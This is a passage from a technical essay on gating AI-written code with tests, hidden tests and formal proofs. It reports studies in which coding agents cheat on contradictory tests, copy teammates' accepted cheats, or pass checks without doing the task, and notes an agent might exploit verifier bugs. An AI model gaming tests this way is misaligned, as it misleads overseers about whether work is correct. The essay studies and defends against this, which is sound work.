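Failed attempts can also make later ones less likely to succeed. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this by giving the first attempt one probability of success and every later attempt another, because the failure remains in the text the agent works from. If those probabilities are 50% and 30%, at least one of five attempts succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 97% if every attempt had a 50% chance. Starting each attempt with a clean context avoids this, but loses whatever the agent had worked out.

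The more worrying possibility is that the agent adapts to the gate. *Bounded Loops* (2026) warns that the false-accept rate may rise from one attempt to the next because the agent is adjusting to "the only signal the gate emits", but the study had too few runs to check this.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on this question. Agents attempted 30 large programming tasks, from a parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests used those features in combination. Nearly all agents ended up passing the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. More rounds of improvement didn't close the gap between visible and hidden results, and the worst gaps often widened. In one run, the search discarded a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, and kept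 a program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

However, deliberate cheating was rare in Zhao and colleagues' sample. In most of the failing programs, the features worked alone but not together, the kind of defect an honest programmer produces when trying only to pass the tests.

### How often agents pass a check without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with tasks that an agent can't pass honestly, because existing tests have been changed to contradict the written specification. In the first version, a single expected answer is wrong. In the second version, two tests require different answers to the same input. The agent is told to follow the specification and to stop and report a faulty test, so the cheating rate is the pass rate.

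GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter problems. The wording of the instructions also affected how often it cheated. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one set of instructions and 1% under the strictest.

Repeated attempts had a surprisingly small effect. Averaged over all models, allowing up to ten submissions with feedback raised the honest pass rate on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory version from 33% to 38%. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of cheating, the cheating rate over ten submissions would have been 98%. So cheating seems to depend mostly on the model and the task, and much less on how many times the gate rejects the code.

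Tests of newer models suggest the same. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks with up to three submissions each. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Half of the cheating occurred by the agent's fourth turn, and 16 of the 55 cases occurred before the agent had run any tests. The number of earlier failed test runs predicted cheating no better than chance. Capping attempts therefore does little to prevent this kind of false accept, although it works well against wrong code that passes by luck.

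How a team describes its gate can matter more than the number of attempts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat. When agents read nothing about how code was accepted, 4 of 68 cheated. When agents working alone read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. These agents all ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

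In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) test a broader range of temptations and find overall cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Their software category instead measures how often an agent looks for the existing fix when it should write its own, with rates from 0% for three of the nine agents to 68%.

### Caps, hidden tests and fresh tests

The simplest remedy is to escalate to a person after a few failed attempts. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a cap of two attempts loses 8 correct submissions and avoids 54 defective ones. It also sends 98 tasks to a person, but the agent could never have done 90 of them.

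The right cap on attempts depends on how quickly the agent succeeds when it can. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that, in runs that reached a correct patch, the first edit was correct 38–82% of the time, and agents needed 1.3 to 3.6 different patches on average. That suggests a cap of perhaps three to five attempts for ordinary bug repairs. For proofs with a faithful specification, cost is the only reason to cap attempts. The gate should count attempts per task, since otherwise anyone can reset the count by opening a new pull request.

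An agent can also escalate before it reaches the cap. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The drop in honest passes was fairly small.

Hiding the tests is more drastic. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, it cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered the pass rate on the ordinary tasks, since agents lost useful information. Hidden tests can also reject correct code. Before the stronger tests that rejected 20% of patches could be used, tests for 53 of the 500 tasks had to be repaired or removed because they demanded details of one particular solution that other correct solutions needn't share. And a hidden test doesn't stay hidden if the gate returns its failures to the agent. To avoid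 this, the gate can let the agent iterate against visible tests, then run the hidden ones once at the end and send any failure to a reviewer instead.

Zhao and colleagues tried showing the agent more tests, with mixed results. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9, but adding more visible tests on a compiler task widened it by 25 points.

Fresh random tests for each attempt remove the reward for fitting the code to a particular input, but they also give faulty code another chance to pass by luck. The tolerant server passed a batch of 1,000 random tests about 78% of the time. If the gate draws a new batch for each submission, an agent that submits the same faulty server twice gets it through about 95% of the time. The gate should therefore keep every counterexample it finds and rerun them all on later attempts, along with the fresh tests.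 Fresh tests need a specification that can compute the right answer for any new input, which the echo server has but many projects lack. Varying how the tests are made also helps. *Probe to Generate* reports that its method exposed 329 wrong patches and an older method exposed 129, with only 14 exposed by both.

The gate should record how many attempts the code took to pass, whatever the cap. *Bounded Loops* points out that if two teams use the same agent and the same gate, but one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten, they produce identical certificates for code of quite different quality. A reviewer who sees "passed on attempt 4" has good reason to read the code more closely.

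The gate and the reviewer should keep that record, and other agents shouldn't see the rejected code. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, and the cheat they saw was nearly always labelled "rejected".

### How an accepted error affects later changes

Agents rarely stop after one change, and the next change builds on whatever the gate accepted. To measure the effect, Cuadron and Gupta turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent handled the requests one at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and submitted its work when it judged the request complete. Hidden tests then checked the work, but the agent never received the results, so any mistake stayed in the code.

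Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of requests when no earlier requests were still failing, and 78.1% when three or more were. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 93.9% and 69.1%. Some of the drop is because difficult requests cluster together. But when agents attempted the same requests starting from the human developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than when they started from code with an undetected mistake. Agent-written code that the tests had verified was almost as good a starting point as human code.

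The agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of the failing tests, and on average they completed 51% of the chains. When they got a single message that verification had failed and one chance to repair the code, they completed 59%, and a repaired mistake no longer harmed the next request. But with these repairs, the share of chains in which some working test broke along the way rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

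These are ordinary Python projects, and the tests don't look for security flaws. At a trust boundary, the later code might not fail any tests. For example, if an agent builds a program on top of the tolerant echo server, and that program trusts every byte it receives, both programs can pass their own tests.

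## How can one tell whether the specification says what was meant?

Fresh tests, hidden tests and proofs all check code against its specification, so they don't help when the specification is wrong. Philipp's agents completed proofs for a faulty FrodoKEM encoder and a faulty SSH key derivation because no contract covered either fault. Such gaps are hard to find because there is nothing authoritative to compare a specification with; as Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization*, only the user knows what they meant.

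Agarwal and colleagues define faithfulness with two sets of input-output pairs. Let *I* be the set of pairs that the author intends, and *S* the set that the specification allows. The specification is faithful if

*S* = *I*

For the echo server, *I* pairs every message with exactly one response. It contains the message 00 02 "hello" paired with a refusal, but not the same message paired with "he". (If an input violates the precondition, the contract demands nothing of the output, so for a gate it makes sense to count every output for that input as allowed.)

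A specification is too weak if *S* contains a pair outside *I*. Code that produces this pair can still pass verification, which is a false accept. The contract that covers only well-formed messages is too weak because it allows any response to 00 02 "hello". A specification is too strong if *S* lacks a pair in *I*. Correct code that produces this pair then fails the check, which is a false reject. A contract that demanded a refusal whenever *n* is 0 would fail the correct server on the message 00 00. The same specification can be too weak on some inputs and too strong on others.

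Since *I* exists only in the author's head, every method compares *S* with some substitute for it, and the substitute can be wrong too.

### Checking against known answers

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal and colleagues measured how often AI agents write faithful specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website. For each problem, an agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 to turn the English description into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. Hidden tests checked the result, by proof where possible and otherwise by running the specification as compiled code.

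One of their illustrations is a search for the leftmost position of a number *k* in a sorted array. Positions count from 0, and the answer is −1 if *k* isn't there. There are four ways to get the specification wrong, and each needs its own group of tests:

| Faulty specification | Test that exposes it | Effect at a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition demands that each number be larger than the last | Valid input: 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | False accepts, because nothing checks the code on arrays with repeats |
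| Precondition checks only the array's length | Invalid input: 3, 2, 3 | False rejects, because correct code may fail on unsorted arrays |
| Postcondition never allows −1 | Correct output: −1 for *k* = 24 in the first array | False rejects |
| Postcondition allows any position that holds *k* | Wrong output: 3 for *k* = 20 in the first array, where the answer is 1 | False accepts |

A precondition that excludes too many inputs weakens the whole specification, because the code can do anything on the excluded inputs.

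Good wrong answers are harder to collect than correct ones. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs mainly from Codeforces "hacks", in which a contestant submits an input designed to break a rival's program that has already passed the official tests. If the website rejects the input as invalid, it becomes an invalid-input test. If the input is valid and the program fails on it, the program's output becomes a wrong-output test. The wrong answers therefore come from real programmers' mistakes. On average, a problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs. A specification succeeds only if it passes every test.

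Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1) succeeded on 21.5–25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. Most of these models now have successors, but no newer scores seem to be public.

GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had covered only what a specification must allow. So on about 19% of the problems, its specification allowed all the correct behaviour but also some incorrect behaviour. The agents' three sample tests all showed correct behaviour, so they did not reveal this.

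GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it couldn't specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have a single right answer for each input and for which it had written a faulty specification. The model wrote correct Python for 153 of them.

The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. Of the 191 that compiled but failed a test, it approved 49 (26%). A different model might have judged better, since a model that misread the problem when writing the specification may well misread it again.

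Tests check a contract on only a sample of inputs. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13,716 files in which an AI had written both a contract and its proof. Input-output tests rejected 23.6% of the files that Verus had accepted. Among the files that passed the tests, Verus could prove the contract equivalent to the reference contract in only 63.2%. The remaining contracts aren't necessarily wrong, because a failed proof doesn't show that two contracts differ.

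The reference contracts weren't fully reliable either. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 of the 762 as suspicious and found likely defects in 36 of those. After they repaired one of the 36, 10 of the 11 AI-written contracts that had disagreed with the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

A team writing a new permission check has no archive of rivals' attacks to draw on, but it can still write down a few wrong answers along with the right ones. For the echo server, the single entry "00 02 'hello' must not produce 'he'" would show that the contract covering only well-formed messages is too weak, because that contract allows this output.

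### Making mistakes on purpose

Wrong answers can also be generated automatically. Mutation makes a small change to correct code or its output and checks whether the specification still allows the result.

Suppose a mutation tool changes the `==` in the correct echo server to `>=`, which gives the tolerant server. The verifier checks this mutant against the contract. Verification should fail, and it does if the contract is strict. If the contract covers only well-formed messages, the mutant verifies, and the team knows that the contract has a gap. Nobody has to think of the message 00 02 "hello" as a test case, because the verifier covers every message.

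Output mutation takes a known input and its correct output, then changes the output. If the input is 00 05 "hello", changing the reply to "hellp" reveals nothing, because both contracts forbid that reply. The gap shows up only if the inputs include a malformed message. But output mutation needs no code, so a team can use it before the agent starts work.

Lahiri describes a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The contract required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but it allows an empty result for any two lists. Many weak specifications similarly restrict what a program may return without requiring it to return anything. A useful first check is therefore whether a trivial program, such as a server that refuses every message, satisfies the specification.

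*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that applies output mutation to contracts for Java methods. The tool gives each contract four scores: how often the precondition admits valid inputs and excludes invalid ones, and how often the postcondition allows correct outputs and forbids altered ones. It leaves out a case if the prover can prove neither that the contract allows it nor that the contract forbids it.

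Scoring preconditions and postconditions separately helps because they can need opposite repairs. One AI-written contract covered a method that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition was too weak, since it let the method turn "a" into any capital letter, while the precondition was too strong, since it excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

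Misu and colleagues applied the scores to 14,936 contracts that had passed the verifier. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition scores. The worst results came from Houdini, an older tool that starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. Its contracts passed the verifier for 94% of the methods in one benchmark, more than any AI system's. But in 91% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the verifier had proved nothing about the method.

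Most of the AI models in that comparison are old, but newer agents also benefited from the scores. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote adequate contracts for 60% of the methods in one benchmark when it had only the verifier, and for 75% when it could also see the scores. On a harder benchmark, the share rose from 25% to 41%. These results come from separate tests that the agent never saw. Claude Code, running the older Sonnet 4.6, improved less, and fewer of its contracts passed verification because stronger contracts are harder to prove.

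These scores are only approximate. Two human raters agreed with the tool's overall judgement on 67 of 100 contracts.

Scores from code mutation can be misleading in a different way. For the method that swaps case, a mutation tool made 33 altered versions, or mutants. Verification failed for 94% of them with an exact contract, 36% with the faulty one and 9% with an empty one. These scores rank the contracts correctly, but no contract could reach 100% because two mutants behaved exactly like the original. Across a sample of contracts, only 27% of the failures came from a postcondition that ruled out the mutant's behaviour. The rest were timeouts or unrelated errors in the changed code. *KBSpec* (2026) reports completeness scores of about 80% for contracts by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 that passed the verifier. If timeouts inflate those scores too, the contracts are weaker than the scores suggest.

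### When the code may be wrong too

Mutation testing relies on the original code being correct. Suppose an agent writes the tolerant server and a contract that requires its tolerant behaviour. If a mutation tool changes `>=` back to `==`, it repairs the server, but the contract rejects the repaired version and the mutation score counts that rejection as a success. A high score shows that the contract fits the code closely, whether or not the code is right.

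Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. A model received the English requirement and a program, and wrote a specification without being told whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should have made verification fail if the program was wrong.

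Each of the three models tested wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Many of the other specifications were invalid or too complicated to classify. The most dangerous specifications let a wrong program pass verification, which happened for 3.7% of the wrong programs with GPT-5.5, 7.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 9.2% with GPT-5.4 mini. In 60% of these cases, the specification described the program's faulty behaviour as if it were the requirement, rather than just being too weak.

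A false-accept rate of 3.7% may sound low, but only 25% of the correct programs verified with GPT-5.5's specifications. If 20% of submissions are defective, as in the earlier cost example, the share of verified code that is defective is

0.2 × 0.037 / (0.2 × 0.037 + 0.8 × 0.252) ≈ 3.5%

This is slightly worse than the 2.6% for the test suite in that example, and the gate would still have to send the code to a reviewer. A proof against a specification that an AI wrote while looking at the code can therefore be worth no more than a decent set of tests. (Wang, Chen and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, so current agents would probably do better.)

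They also tried HoarePrompt, a method that uses no proofs. A language model describes in English what holds at each point in the program, then gives a verdict. With GPT-5.5, on 557 of the programs, it accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones. By the same calculation, about 1.8% of the accepted code would be defective. Informal reasoning did better than proof here because the specifications were so poor.

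Repairing the specification after a failed verification didn't solve the problem. For wrong programs, the share of GPT-5.5's specifications that were faithful peaked after the first round of repairs and then fell. The verifier reports only that the code and the specification disagree, and the model can remove the disagreement by changing either one.

Hiding the code from the model would prevent it from copying the code's mistakes. But when GPT-5.5 saw only the requirement and the function's signature, just 10% of the correct programs verified, because it couldn't write invariants for loops it hadn't seen. One compromise is to write the contract from the requirement first and add the invariants after the model sees the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried this but let the model revise the contract at the second stage, and it made almost no difference. Fixing the contract at the first stage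 might work better.

### Writing the specification twice

If there are no known answers and the code may be wrong, one can have a model write the specification several times and see whether the versions agree. A solver can check whether two versions are equivalent on every input. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the versions can agree and still be wrong.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the largest position at which a list's value drops, or −1 if it never does. In 30 attempts by Qwen3.6-Flash, the most common specification appeared eight times and wrongly allowed −1 for every list. The correct one appeared five times, so a vote among the attempts would have chosen the wrong one.

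One approach is to make the model write the specification in two artificial languages. A program cuts ten of the model's attempts into fragments, which become the building blocks of the languages. It cuts them in different places for each language, so the model has to put the same formula together in two different ways. The system accepts a version only if a solver proves it equivalent to a version in the other language.

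Depending on the model and the benchmark, 50–81% of the accepted specifications were correct according to tests, compared with 28–70% for a vote. Even in the method's best case, about a fifth weren't confirmed correct. The method accepted a specification for only 30% of tasks on an easier set of problems and 9% on a harder set. Dai and colleagues used fairly small models, and the low coverage mostly reflects how rarely those models wrote a correct specification at all. Using two languages made shared mistakes less common but didn't eliminate them. On the easier set, two wrong specifications had the same meaning 21.9% of the time when they were in different languages and 25.2% when they were in the same language. On the harder set, the figures were 5.7% and 10.1%.

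Disagreement between specifications can be as useful as agreement. One task is to check whether any rotation of a second word occurs inside a first word, but its description doesn't cover an empty second word. For that case, all ten specifications in one language gave "yes", while eight of the ten in the other gave "no". A gate could escalate by sending the requirement's author a precise question about what the result should be when the second word is empty.

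The second version can also be in English. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement without seeing the specification. One contract was for a function that should remove the first element of a list, but the first model translated it as keeping all elements except the last, which made the mismatch obvious. A model that has just read "removes the front element" is more likely to overlook the wrong index in the contract.

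The method was tested on contracts for textbook programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. All 182 faulty examples passed verification, but the method caught 94.5% of them. It also wrongly disputed about 8% of the faithful ones. On theorem statements in three other formal languages, its average accuracy on faithful and faulty examples was 88–91%, compared with 80–82% for a single model that saw both the requirement and the specification. In a variant where the judge also saw the specification, the method with the strongest judge had almost no advantage over a single well-instructed model, so separate steps may matter less as models improve. Most of the faults were artificial edits, which may be easier to spot than a real misreading of a standard.

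### Is it worth formalizing intent?

Lahiri argues that turning informal intentions into checkable specifications should be a research priority. Many users never look at the code AI writes for them, so specifications become the main way to check that it does what they wanted. A specification needn't be complete to be useful. Lahiri describes a range of specifications, from individual tests, through conditions checked while the program runs, to contracts for proof and special-purpose languages from which a tool generates correct code.

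A single test can settle an ambiguity with little effort. A program that removes duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could return 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if the user wants repeated numbers gone altogether, 1, 3, 4. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they differ and has the user choose the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. For the echo server, the user might have to choose whether 00 02 "hello" should produce "he" or a refusal.

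One of the more demanding approaches has worked at a trust boundary. A system called 3DGen translates the English text of network standards into a language for describing message formats, and an existing tool turns the descriptions into parsers with proofs of correctness. Together they have produced parsers for 20 standard formats. The proof guarantees that the parser matches the description, but someone still has to check the description against the standard.

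*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay hosted by Imperial College London, objects that a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Formalizing intent would then only move the work. The essay adds that people who write code by hand work out what they want as they go, whereas a formal specification requires them to work it all out in advance.

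The results support the claim that specifications are hard to write. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct code for most of the problems it had failed to specify, and *VeriBench* found that the theorems of three coding agents covered at most 11% of what the reference theorems stated. Whether specifications are also long depends on the software. Cedar's Lean model has about a seventh as many lines as its Rust code, while the proof about Signal's encryption relies on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. The objection is weakest for parsers and permission checks, where a gate matters most, because they often have short rules and long implementations.

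Lahiri's answer is that a partial specification is enough. For a gate, this holds for rejecting code but not for accepting it. Code that passes may still be wrong, because a partial specification leaves out some requirements. But if the few rules it contains are correct, any code that breaks one is defective. The rule about the length of replies, for example, is enough to reject a server with the Heartbleed fault.

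## What can fail outside the part that the specification covers?

Code with a faithful specification and a complete proof can still be vulnerable. It may break a security rule that nobody wrote down, depend on other code that nobody verified, or reveal a secret through the time it takes to run. The program that checked the proof may also have a bug.

### Security rules that nobody wrote down

Someone who asks an agent for a document importer will describe the formats it has to read, but may not think to add that it must never write files outside the import folder when it unpacks an archive. An importer that doesn't enforce this rule handles every ordinary archive correctly and passes its functional tests, but an attacker can build an archive that makes it overwrite files elsewhere on the machine.

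In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow such rules when nobody states them. They started from 150 real vulnerabilities in software in seven languages. For each one, they removed the vulnerable code and described what the missing code had to do, deliberately keeping the description weak enough to fit both the vulnerable version and the repaired one. Agents wrote the missing code at three scales (single functions, whole files and a larger part of the project), for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden functional tests checked the result, and hidden security tests attacked the running program.

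The six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6–91.3% of the tasks, but passed both sets of tests on only 16.4–25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined result. Even if the agent with the best combined result had the lowest functional pass rate, the share of its working code that failed the security tests would be

1 − 25.1/73.6 ≈ 66%

so for every agent, at least 66% of the code that passed the functional tests was vulnerable. With a loss of 100,000 per defect, the gate in the cost example would reject such code.

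Ordinary code is surely more secure than these results suggest, because every task contained a known security pitfall and the selection favoured vulnerabilities that needed large, complicated fixes. The results are better evidence of how little functional tests reveal about security than of how often agents write vulnerable code.

Agents that took more turns didn't write more secure code. They almost never avoided weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy. An agent may have learned that archives are dangerous, but it can't infer which employees may read which records unless somebody tells it. Success at one scale was also a poor predictor of success at another. The best agent passed both sets of tests at all three scales for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

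*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with 307 smaller tasks in Python, C++ and JavaScript. The strongest of ten models wrote code that was both correct and secure on fewer than 15% of the tasks in each language, although its functional pass rate on Python was nearly 39%. Two of the three coding agents tested did no better than a comparable model writing the code directly.

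In one example from Patir and colleagues, two programs receive a request for a file that they shouldn't open. Both return an empty result and exit normally, but the first tried to open the file and failed, while the second rejected the path before touching the file system. A differential test that compares only outputs would find no difference. Patir and colleagues had a language model read a trace of each run and judge whether the program itself had blocked the request. A gate could get a more repeatable verdict by running the code in an isolated environment that records every file access, and failing the test if the program tries to reach outside its folder.

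A proof also covers only the behavior that its specification describes. Philipp notes that the specification for one of his verified proof checkers requires only that the checker never accept a bad proof. A checker that also copied its input to an extra output channel would satisfy that specification. Similarly, an echo server that saved every payload to a public file would satisfy the four-line specification, as long as it sent the right reply. The specification for boundary code should therefore limit what the code may read, write and send, as well as what it returns.

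### The unverified code next door

In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved properties of the result, which is known as lean-zip. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented it with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems is that, for any data *x* smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

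This guarantee holds for every possible *x*, but it covers decompression only of data that lean-zip itself compressed. An attacker can send a file that no compressor ever produced.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 attack on the lean-zip library. The blogger told a Claude agent to look for vulnerabilities, after removing the proofs and documentation so that it wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to code and watch for crashes, for about 19 hours. In nearly 106 million runs, they found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two other faults.

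One bug was in the ZIP archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file contains a field that gives the size of its compressed data. The parser requested that much data without checking the field against the file's actual size, so a 156-byte file with the field set to several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + *n*. If *n* is the largest 64-bit number, the sum is

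24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23

which wraps round to 23. The runtime then reads up to *n* bytes of the file into a space of about 23 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this too. As with Heartbleed, the program believed a length field that the attacker had written, and the wrap-around is the one that broke the echo server at 65,535.

The absence of memory faults is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the proofs. Lean is a memory-safe language, so unproved Lean code would probably have done nearly as well, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes won't detect a wrong output. The two faults are more informative. The archive parser needed its own specification, and the runtime fault could affect any Lean program that stores bytes, however good its proofs are.

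### The dispute over libcrux

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, calls the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them the verification boundary. The paper presents 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, from the German company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. (Kobeissi writes "CE Labs", the name of a spin-off that Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) introduced in June.)

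The faults in the unverified code were mostly simple. On some ARM processors, libcrux used a fallback for a missing instruction and passed it the wrong arguments. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), this corrupted SHA-3 hashes, which led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, describes other faults in *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). In hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library reused numbers that must never repeat under the same key. In another component, the verified decryption routine correctly reported a corrupted message, but the unverified code around it responded by crashing, so anyone who could send one malformed message could stop the program.

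Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that bugs in verified libraries usually turn up outside the part that the specification covers. His example is HACL*, an older library that he helped to build. It has about 135,000 lines of C generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of supporting C code from the compiler, little more than 1% of the total. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the supporting code. Bhargavan considers that a success, since reviewers know where to look. He added that nobody had so far found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

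In *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, answered with three bugs. The first was in the specification for decompressing numbers in ML-KEM. To round a division to the nearest whole number, you add half the divisor before dividing. The specification added 1,664, which is right for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, but in decompression the divisor is a power of two. With a divisor of 2, the specification turned 0 into 832 instead of leaving it at 0. The second was an encryption step missing from the specification. The third was a lemma claiming that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit.

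In the first two cases, the running code was correct and only the specification was wrong, so these errors didn't weaken anyone's encryption. But it should have been impossible to prove that the code met the specification. Symbolic Software found that the build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. For the false lemma, checking was off by default because the module was slow to verify, and no automated run ever turned it on. The project's status file listed the module as fully verified, but a comment at the top of the source file gave it a lower status.

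Bhargavan had written that Cryspen must reverify all the code before merging any change. That can't have been true for these modules if Symbolic Software quotes the build settings correctly. Kobeissi's count of four faults in "verified" specifications and proofs is a little high, because at least some of those proofs had never run. It would be fairer to say that people wrongly believed a machine had checked them.

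Cryspen has since fixed two more faults in its signature code that Symbolic Software (2026) reported, and it promised in *libcrux 0.0.4* to publish a security advisory for every release that fixes bugs. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but large differences in how the two projects document their coverage and rerun their proofs.

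### Timing leaks

Some leaks don't affect any output. Suppose a server compares a visitor's 16-byte access token with the secret one:

```
def same(guess, secret):
    for i in range(16):
        if guess[i] != secret[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

The contract is that `same` returns true exactly when the two tokens are equal, and a prover can confirm that it does. But the loop stops at the first wrong byte, so the server takes slightly longer to refuse a guess whose first byte is right. An attacker can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the slowest and move on to the second. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses, compared with up to 2^128 for someone guessing blindly. (Over a network, the attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out random delays.)

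A safe version checks all 16 bytes before returning, and its result matches the leaky version's for every pair of tokens. An ordinary contract describes one run at a time, but a rule against timing leaks compares two runs that differ only in the secret. It requires the code to take the same branches and read the same memory addresses in both.

Code written by experts has had such timing leaks. In late 2023, one was found in the reference implementation of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, and Symbolic Software found it in its own Kyber library as well. Verification can help if it includes a rule about secrets. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (2024), Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues credit their development method with helping to find a new timing bug in several other Kyber implementations.

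Checking the source code isn't enough, because compilers rearrange code to make it faster. Bhargavan warns that a compiler can introduce secret-dependent branches into the machine code even when the source code has none. The libcrux documentation says that compiled programs are not verified against side channels, although the developers try to keep secrets from affecting the source code's control flow.

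One remedy is to prove that the assembly code meets its specification and resists timing attacks. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an ML-KEM implementation with both proofs. It is as fast as unverified code written for the same processors, and its developers were preparing it for use in Signal's contact-discovery service. A separate timing test, like those in Philipp's project, takes less work but can miss small leaks. Either way, the gate should check the compiled program that will go into service, and check it again after a compiler upgrade.

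### When the checker is wrong

Philipp also tested the tools that produce verdicts. He checked solvers and proof checkers against independent tools and found soundness defects in five solvers and three checkers. Some of the defects are very small. For example, the checker drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it takes −010 to mean −8. Suppose a formula requires *x*₈ to be true and *x*₁₀ to be false, with the 10 written as 010. Both conditions can hold at once, but drat-trim interprets them as requiring *x*₈ to be both true and false, and accepts a one-line proof that the formula cannot be satisfied.

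The solver z3 gave a wrong result on the question of whether there is a set *B* of numbers from 0 to 3 that contains 0 and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} qualifies, but z3 returned "unsatisfiable", which a gate would have accepted as a proof.

Checking the solver's proof catches many errors of this kind, but not all. A new solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions, so it could report a contradiction with a condition that no longer applied and attach a valid proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was correct, but for a different problem. The receiver has to check that the proof is for the query it sent, which is why Necula's receiver recomputed the formula itself.

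Errors can also arise before the solver runs. Philipp knows of three bugs in the part of Verus that translates Rust into logic. Each lets ordinary-looking code verify with a false postcondition. A certificate for the solver's answer doesn't catch these bugs, because the solver correctly answers a query that was translated wrongly.

None of the solver defects affects the queries that Verus generates for Philipp's programs, and the maintainers of z3 and the solver clasp dealt with his reports within three days. The risk is probably small for a programmer who isn't trying to fool the verifier. It is greater for an agent that keeps trying variants until one passes, because a variant could pass by triggering a bug in the verifier.

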